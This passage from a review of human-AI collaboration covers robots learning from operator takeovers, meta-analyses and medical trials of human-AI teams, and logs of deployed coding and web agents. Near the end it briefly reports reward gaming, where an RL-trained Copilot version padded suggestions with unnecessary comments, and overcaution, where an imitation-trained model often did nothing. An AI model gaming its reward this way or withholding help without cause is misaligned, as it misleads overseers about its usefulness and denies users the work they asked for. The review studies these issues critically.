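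ROVE therefore splits a takeover into an adaptation stage and a recovery stage, and puts a penalty of 500 at the border between them. Every ordinary step carries a penalty of 1. If the recovery takes 100 steps, its first step is worth −100. A fumbling movement 20 steps before the border is worth about −620, because the 500 penalty is still ahead. The robot's own movements before the takeover are worth even less.

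The system learns these values from robot data and from videos of people doing the same tasks by hand. It gives extra weight to better outcomes, because a plain average over fumbled and clean recoveries would underrate situations from which a good recovery is possible. It then labels roughly the most promising 30% of movements as good, trains the policy with these labels, and steers it towards movements labelled good when the robot is working.

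On two tasks, HG-DAgger learned from the same takeovers but did worse than a policy trained only on the original demonstrations. It often moved hesitantly, as its teachers had. Over three rounds of practice and correction, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 attempts) and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster (30 attempts).

It is less clear how much of this is due to the penalty's position. *ROVE* reports that success fell by 30 percentage points when the penalty moved to the start of the takeover, but that test also changed the length of the value estimate's look-ahead. With the longer look-ahead in both versions, moving the penalty lowered success from 65% to 50% (from 13 to 10 of 20 attempts).

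Q-OIL rewards the first moments of a human takeover, while ROVE gives them a lower value. Both choices may be right for their machines, since an operator using a joystick has much less to adapt to. An engineer would need to observe what operators do in the first seconds of a takeover before choosing between the two methods.

### Better than what the robot was about to do

A correction also implies a comparison, because the operator found the robot's proposed action bad enough to replace with another. The operator's action can be better than the robot's even if it is far from ideal.

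Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store both actions and train the policy to move towards the human's and away from its own rejected one. Reinforcement learning on the outcome continues alongside. A learned weight controls how strongly each comparison counts, and its target is

1 / (1 + exp(−(value of human's action − value of robot's present action)))

When the two actions are equally good, the target is 0.5. As the robot improves, the difference shrinks or turns negative, and the old correction loses some, but never all, of its influence. With rewards of 0 or 1, the difference will mostly lie between −1 and 1, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73.

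One of their tasks shows why the comparison can provide information that the reward doesn't. The robot has to press a bell, and it gets the same reward however it does so. Policies trained without the preferences tended to approach quickly from the side, which can tip the bell over, so the operators kept guiding the arm to come down from above.

Mo and colleagues compared five other methods with theirs on a real arm. These are the success rates without human help after training, for OHP-RL and three of the five:

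| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

SiLRI combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the operators' corrections. On the sandbag task it succeeded 66% of the time, almost as often as OHP-RL at 68%. When the operators only moved the arm out of danger, rather than guiding it back to a good path, SiLRI's success rate fell to 30% and OHP-RL's to 52%. Moving the arm out of danger is a poor demonstration of how to move a sandbag, but it is still better than what the arm was about to do.

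The operator can make this comparison earlier if the robot shows its plan. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that draws the arm's next 30 movements (one and a half seconds of motion) as coloured trails in the real workspace. The operator takes over when the trails lead somewhere bad. The policy keeps producing plans during the takeover, and the system pairs each rejected plan with what the robot did instead from the same position. In the casino, by contrast, the agent learns the person's intention before anyone acts.

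After only five episodes with corrections, this method succeeded in 70.3% of attempts on average over four tasks, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary corrections. With a pretrained vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. Both comparisons change the timing of the corrections and the training method together. Jiang and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment, with 25 attempts per task. Averaged over the four tasks, the success rates were:

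| Training method | Corrections without a preview | Corrections with a preview | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correction | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Prefer the correction to the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The gain came from combining early correction with preference training. Early correction alone barely helped, and preference training alone did slightly worse than copying. In the last column, with two previewed and three ordinary episodes, copying did nearly as well as the full method while preference training did very poorly, which is harder to explain. Adding previewed corrections to an existing log of ordinary ones and then training on preferences may therefore be risky.

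A robot that people correct only after something has gone wrong learns from many recovery movements, and may later perform them when nothing is wrong. With either training method, policies trained on the early, previewed corrections made these unnecessary movements about a tenth as often.

### Replacing the person at the joystick

If people mostly react to a lack of progress, software may be able to do the same. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao et al., 2026) adds up how far recent gains in estimated value have fallen short of an expected rate, then multiplies the total by the distance from success. If the robot should gain 0.02 per step but has gained nothing for ten steps, the shortfall is 0.2, ignoring the discount on older steps. At an estimated value of 0.3, the score is 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14. At 0.9 it is only 0.02, so the system reacts more slowly when the robot is stuck just short of the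 goal, where a peg is quite likely to jam.

When the score passes a threshold, the system searches its record of earlier interventions for a similar failure, picks a good situation that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it. A person can still take over.

In the successor, Lin and colleagues let the software choose between the learning policy and two kinds of automatic help. One guides the gripper back to the path of a successful demonstration. The other runs a program for the task, such as one that reopens the gripper and tries the grasp again. The system regularly runs the policy without help to test whether it still needs any, and lengthens these periods when the policy does well.

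Both teams used the same type of arm and five tasks each, three of which they had in common:

| Experiment | Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Imitation of 20 demonstrations per task | 54% | None |
| | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
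| | AutoSERL, guided by one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Despite the 0.8% figure, the robot was under some form of assistance for 56% of its training steps, and nearly all of that assistance was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks they tested. The program and the demonstrations provided much of the knowledge that an operator would otherwise have supplied through the joystick. UniIntervene also needs data from earlier interventions before it can begin, and its 14.6% figure apparently excludes them.

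On one task, transferring a ring, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its own success rate, measured separately, rose from 0% to 88%. This is stronger evidence of growing skill than a falling number of interventions would be.

How often someone takes over seems to depend a good deal on the operator and their instructions, so intervention rates are hard to compare between laboratories. On the three shared tasks (inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel), people controlled the arm for an average of 37% of HIL-SERL's steps in the first experiment and 60% in the second, even though the algorithm and the type of arm were the same and the two papers had several authors in common.

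Success rates have a similar problem. HIL-SERL succeeded in more than 80% of attempts in both of these experiments, in 16% with the sandbag, and hardly at all within the step limit that Teegavarapu and colleagues set. The tasks and training times differed, but each of these teams was also comparing HIL-SERL with its own method. Teams usually adapt the public code for rival methods to their own robot, and they naturally know their own method better than the ones they adapt. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which shapes the robot's value estimates around the human's actions, adapted HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI in this way.

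### Who the operators were and what the robots could see

The measurements of human timing and quality come from eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely. A warehouse worker in their first week might wait longer or correct less well, while someone with years at the same bin might do much better. Only one person supervised Q-OIL on the single-armed real robot. In most of the other experiments, the operators were probably members of the research teams, and an operator who knows which method is running may unintentionally give it slightly better corrections.

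The tasks were short. A trained policy pressed the bell in about two and a half seconds and moved the sandbag in about eight. Mo and colleagues found that learning became harder as tasks grew longer. In a half-hour job, the benefit of a correction may also appear only much later, which makes its value harder to estimate.

The judgment that corrections were poor depends on the reference policy, whose value estimates count only the steps to success. An operator who slows down to avoid scraping the table therefore gets a bad score. The estimates are also likely to be least accurate for movements that the reference policy rarely made, and human corrections may include many of these. The operators also couldn't turn the gripper, which probably made some of their detours unavoidable. These limitations less easily explain the finding that people made negative progress in 30% of takeovers, though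 some of those takeovers may have begun with a sensible step back.

None of these experiments tested an operator who knew something relevant that the robot could not observe. When four participants compared the six methods, the simulated robot received the exact state of the scene as numbers, while the people had to judge it from two camera pictures. If anything, the robot had the better view. A low score for corrections under these conditions is weak evidence about how useful corrections would be from an operator who can see that a carton's base is wet when the robot cannot. Researchers could test this by hiding one property of the objects, such as their weight, from the robot, showing it to half of the operators, and comparing the two groups' corrections.

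Nearly all the methods that outperformed copying also had a clear success signal, such as whether a bell rang. On the bell task, OHP-RL's success fell from 100% to 34% when Mo and colleagues trained the policy on preferences without the outcome. HACO, which ignores the outcome altogether, never succeeded there. The main exception is Jiang and colleagues' method of previewed corrections, which learns from demonstrations and comparisons alone. A warehouse that learns of a cracked jar a week later, or never, could still use this method, but it would rely on its operators to recognise a bad plan.

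## Experiments and trials with human decision makers

Most of the robot experiments measured what a robot could do unaided after training. A doctor or a stock manager usually keeps working with the system, so the relevant measure is whether the two together decide better than either would alone.

### The usual result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They accepted an experiment only if it measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, since a gain over the human alone doesn't show that the human added anything. Their search returned 5,126 papers, and the 74 that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

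To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The combinations beat humans alone by 0.64. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, they fell short by 0.23. On average, the experimenters would have got better results by using the stronger partner and leaving out the other. The sign depended on the circumstances:

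| Experiments | Average g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions (choosing from a fixed set of options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation (open-ended work such as text or images) | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The last row rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, though the difference between creation and decisions is statistically significant.

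In one study in the sample, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

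The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or warehouse. When the two partners are about equally good, the comparison also sets the standard slightly too high, because it uses the higher of two noisy scores. A single accuracy score gives no extra weight to catching rare but disastrous errors, which may be the best reason to keep a person involved.

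### What newer systems change

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

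More capable models haven't removed the problem, and they may make it harder to solve. A stronger AI raises the standard the pair has to beat and leaves fewer cases where the person can improve on its decisions.

Only 54 of 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so much of the new research can't address the question. In those 54, combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work. Explanations from the AI also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the new research they were associated with larger gains over the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

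Individual experiments show that the shortfall is not inevitable. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people who decided how much stock to order. Those who saw a language model's advice, which built on a conventional ordering algorithm, scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, people with the algorithm but no language model or the language model with the algorithm but no person, scored 0.484. This gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

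*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 question-answering games with 23 human players and 16 AI agents. The AI agents outperformed the human teams, but humans and AI agents playing together did better still. This is an exception, because when the AI is stronger than the humans, combining them usually gives worse results than the AI alone. However, the organisers had chosen questions that exploited known weaknesses of AI, so the people had an unusually good opportunity to help.

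Combining opinions that a human and an AI formed separately can easily bring no improvement. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament on the prospects of new ventures, in which combining the best human's forecasts with the best model's did no better than the model alone. The same was true of every other human-model pairing the researchers examined.

How well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones also matters. In the experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in AUC, the probability that an AI is more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the confidence is uninformative, and 1 is perfect. Each increase of 0.1 in AUC added about two percentage points to the pair's accuracy relative to the better partner.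 The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence, perhaps because the confidence of many of those systems was a poor guide to whether they were right.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each decision by whether the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer are right. Suppose the pair always accepts an answer on which both agree. Then only disagreements can make a difference, and for yes-or-no questions

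pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(human right, AI wrong, final right) − P(human wrong, AI right, final wrong)

The first term counts the AI's mistakes that the human corrects. The second counts the AI's right answers that the human overturns, an error researchers call under-reliance. The opposite error is over-reliance, in which the human abandons a right answer to follow the AI's wrong advice. This reduces the first term.

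Take 100 cases. Both partners are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. On 20 only the AI is right, and on 10 only the human is. The AI alone therefore scores 80 and the human alone 70. A person who sticks to their own answer in 60% of the disagreements where they are right, and in 35% of those where they are wrong, brings the pair to

60 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.65 × 20 = 79

which is worse than the AI alone. If the person sticks to only 25% of their wrong answers, the total rises to 81. In this example the person has to be more than twice as likely to hold firm when right as when wrong. Someone who is equally stubborn in both situations can never beat the AI.

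The calculation is the same with the roles reversed, so people's behavior must explain why pairs did so much better when the human was the stronger partner. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a large advantage for the AI can discourage people from correcting it. They also found that a pair could outperform both partners even when people tended to follow the AI too readily, provided the person and the AI made different mistakes.

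Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews several experiments that measured over-reliance among doctors. In one, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show that experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. They don't predict the damage in a real clinic, because the share of wrong suggestions was much higher than a clinical system would produce and no patient depended on the answers.

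An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In another experiment, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

Teaching doctors about AI didn't solve the problem either. In a third experiment, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received its unaltered advice. The experiment had no group of untrained physicians, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

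Under-reliance may explain why physicians using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone in one trial in Sánchez's review. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks where information arrived in stages.

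Over-reliance also causes a problem for an agent that learns from people's decisions. If a radiologist accepts a wrong suggestion from the agent, the log records the agent's mistake as the radiologist's judgment. An agent that imitates the log then learns from its own error as if an expert had confirmed it. Recording the person's answer before showing them the agent's would prevent this and would also supply the intended action that the counterfactual agent needs.

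### Letting the machine decide who looks

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, so the benefit depended on how well they could tell good advice from bad in each case. In a routing design, such as learning to defer, someone decides in advance which cases or subtasks go to the human and which to the machine. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the analysis did this. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better partner alone, but the 95% interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a larger gain.

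Medical researchers have tested routing on a much larger scale. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal numbers, to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the AI-supported arm gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

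An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women was mainly a safety check. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. False positives were equally common in both groups, at 1.5%. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screen that found nothing. The results for all the women, excluding 19, are:

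| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If a standard examination takes two readings, the AI group averaged about 1.1 per woman, so most women in that group had a single reader.

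Gommers and colleagues showed that AI-supported reading met the trial's standard for being no worse on interval cancers, with far less work for radiologists. The trial gives only weak evidence for the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that a press account from ecancer presented as the final result, because the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the known total was about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI support and 6.8 without. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have surfaced later,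 and finding those early may have helped. Others may never have caused any harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many were of each kind.

MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone. And because the trial randomised women to entire screening procedures, it can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. The marks may well account for the extra cancers detected, and the routing for the reduced workload.

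*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, presents Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC), which is closer to learning to defer. CoDoC learns from past cases when to accept an existing diagnostic AI's opinion and when to rely on the clinicians. On records from a British screening programme where two readers examine each mammogram and a further step settles disagreements, it produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also tested it on tuberculosis screening.

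Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical, and CoDoC did not route any real patients. The calculation uses old records and assumes that clinicians would have given the same answers if CoDoC had chosen their cases. But clinicians who know that the machine has already removed the easy cases might become more suspicious and call back more healthy women. A prospective trial like MASAI includes such reactions.

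Neither system learned from its readers as they worked. The MASAI software did not change during the trial, and CoDoC fitted its rule to past cases before the test. The results are therefore evidence for a fixed division of work based on how good the readers were at the time.

### Doctors after months with AI

In colonoscopy, AI marks possible polyps on the live video while the doctor examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous). Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this AI raised the rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

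Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the procedures in both periods. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

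A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, in comments on the website of Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the examinations without it would have found fewer even with no loss of skill. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell at all four centres but by very different amounts. The share of examinations that found cancer did not fall (0.8% before and 1.2% after), but these percentages represent only six and eight cancers.

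A later study in Norway followed doctors through three stages. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
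|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they used the AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than before, but the patients in the last stage were older, and the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for age and other characteristics. For the experienced doctors, none of the differences was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that neither group gained or lost skill.

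This weakens the case for a general loss of skill but does not refute the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm. In the randomised trial of 685 patients, much of the AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, and a doctor who had stopped looking carefully for these could still score well on the Norwegian measure. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. Like the Polish study, this one had no comparison group that never used AI.

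### What a changing human does to a fixed rule

Even an uncertain risk of lost skill matters when an agent measures the human's accuracy once and then defers by a fixed rule. In the earlier example, an agent that is right 80% of the time only just gains by calling an operator who is right 86% of the time. If months of working with the agent lower the operator's unaided accuracy to 80%, each call takes the operator's time without improving accuracy, but the agent keeps deferring because it relies on the old figure.

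If the operator normally sees the agent's suggestion, even an up-to-date record of everyday decisions shows only how well the two do together. When the agent defers without offering an answer, the operator works unaided, as the Polish doctors did when their detection rate fell. The agent therefore needs separate, recent results for unaided decisions.

The agent may not get enough unaided examinations. By the usual rule of thumb, reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 examinations before and 840 after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided examinations each before and 34 after. An agent could detect a change of this size across a large department, but detecting it in one doctor would take years, and the doctor's skill might change again in the meantime.

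The agent's choices could also contribute to changes in the operator's skill. If the agent detects a decline and defers less, the operator gets less practice and may lose more skill. None of these trials tested this cycle, because their software did not adapt to the people using it. A trial could test it by giving one group of operators a fixed share of cases to handle alone, letting an adaptive rule set the share for another group, and testing both groups without AI at regular intervals.

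## Observations of deployed agents

Companies that run coding agents can log approvals, refusals and interruptions by the programmers who work with them every day. These logs can cover far more decisions than a trial could include, and the programmers have their own work at stake. But the logs seldom record whether a decision was right, whereas in most trials with human decision makers the researchers already know the right answers.

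### How programmers share control with a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer types an instruction, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the programmer interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its public programming interface. Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model, Claude, to classify the interactions.

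At the time, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions behind them in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

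Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions may therefore not mean that people stop the agent more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If refusals are independent, a turn with three prompts has about a 9% chance of at least one refusal. Unless the interruption figures include those refusals, a new user who checks every step may stop the agent as often as an experienced user who doesn't.

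The figures for experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, which is heavy use. Their later sessions probably also used better models than their early ones. Anthropic says part of the shift may also come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste as they get to know the product.

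About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, which call for different responses from a learning agent. If a programmer explains that another team is using the test database, the agent should use this hidden information to reconsider its plan. If she points out that the agent has edited the wrong file, a mistake it could have found itself, her correction may be worth imitating.

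On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. So it started many of the handovers itself, as a system that learns to defer should. We can't tell from the log whether the questions were worth asking, because it doesn't record how the agent would have done without an answer.

### What the person brings

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

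The agent typically took about 10 actions per instruction. It took about 8 when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

Claude also rated each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. A session counted as a verified success if the person seemed to achieve their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups. These comparisons adjust for factors including the type and value of the work.

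The relevant expertise was mostly knowledge of the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without being able to write it.

Experts also got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices. Much of that difference probably comes from the tasks they choose. After adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the person's occupation and the model, Anthropic found only 9% more actions per level of expertise. Over the four levels from novice to expert, that compounds to 41% more actions (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures.

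The ratings are also partly circular. One of the signs of expertise was whether the person tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the person. If Claude misunderstood a clear request and wrongly corrected it, the session could therefore end badly and also make the person look like a novice. The classifications agreed well with automatic records of whether code had changed, but those records can't be used to measure expertise. Anthropic also didn't observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

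### Four ways of stepping in

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people working with an agent that operates a web browser. Each person did ten set tasks, such as searching a job site for nutritionist jobs in Ohio, and ten tasks of their own choice. The dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 sessions and records whether the person or the agent took each step. People took 35% of the steps by the dataset's totals, but the averages per task imply only 13% to 18%, so their share of the work is unclear.

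Participants stepped in mainly when the agent made a mistake or got stuck in a loop, did something they didn't want, or couldn't handle part of a website, such as a CAPTCHA. Some people realised they hadn't said which brand of toothpaste they wanted only when they saw the agent about to buy a different one. An agent that applied that correction to everybody would buy the same toothpaste for people who dislike it. It should instead learn each customer's preference, and perhaps learn to ask about brands.

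Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they handed control back:

| Style | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and fairly early, then hands control back |
| Hands-on | Steps in often, fairly late, and alternates with the agent |
| Takeover | Steps in seldom and late, then usually finishes the task |

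The researchers choose how many groups the method produces, and with 20 people there are only about five per group. Still, the differences matter for a robot or web agent that treats a lack of interventions as a sign of good work, as RLIF does. An uninterrupted session is some evidence that the agent did well if the user is collaborative, but hardly any if the user is hands-off.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. They report that the training raised accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the same models did extremely badly without it. The best of the trained models was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention.

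Accuracy is a poor measure of what the model learned, because only about one step in seven involved an intervention. The published scores imply that it caught only 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms, which is still better than guessing. It scored 0.303 for timing, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.293 without special training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers divided the data by session, so the same people could appear in both training and testing, and the model might do worse with people whose data it wasn't trained on.

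Finally, they built an agent that asked for help only when a model predicted an intervention. Sixteen people gave it ratings that averaged 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both agents, and nobody compared them side by side. People may also have rated the new agent higher simply because it asked fewer questions. Comparing it with an agent that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would have tested whether the predictions helped.

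### Training on whether people accept

Code editors collect much simpler feedback. They suggest an edit, and the programmer either presses a key to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor uses these decisions as the reward for reinforcement learning. Its suggestion model, Tab, handled over 400 million requests a day.

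Suppose the designers want Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and takes account of the length of the suggestion. The threshold works like the one in LookOut, the email program that Horvitz built in 1999, except that Tab doesn't have to calculate p explicitly. It learns when to stay quiet from the rewards.

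The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because older versions made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects responses and trains again. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying the two changes, 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, shows that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The same calculation works for three updates to next edit suggestions, a similar feature of GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. It assumes that all the published figures are relative changes and that programmers gave the models equally many chances to make suggestions:

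| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four updates, then, the models mainly became better at withholding suggestions people didn't want. This helps people concentrate, but a higher acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the models wrote more useful code.

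GitHub instead measured acceptance in user tests to decide which version to release, and trained the model through imitation and with a separate model that graded suggestions. Its engineers first tried imitating changes that programmers had submitted for review. The resulting model was overly cautious and often did nothing, because finished changes don't show the intermediate edits, their order, or the moments when programmers leave the code alone. Recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked much better. As the theory of imitation suggests, the examples have to include the situations that the agent will meet.

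Focusing on acceptance rates can also favour trivial suggestions. If programmers accept 60% of suggestions that add three characters and 25% of those that add 80, the short ones have the higher acceptance rate but contribute an average of only 1.8 characters per suggestion, compared with 20 for the long ones. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges this problem with the original Copilot. The company now also counts the characters that people accept and keep, which rose by 20% with a new model. However, longer suggestions aren't necessarily better, and an early version trained with reinforcement learning padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments.

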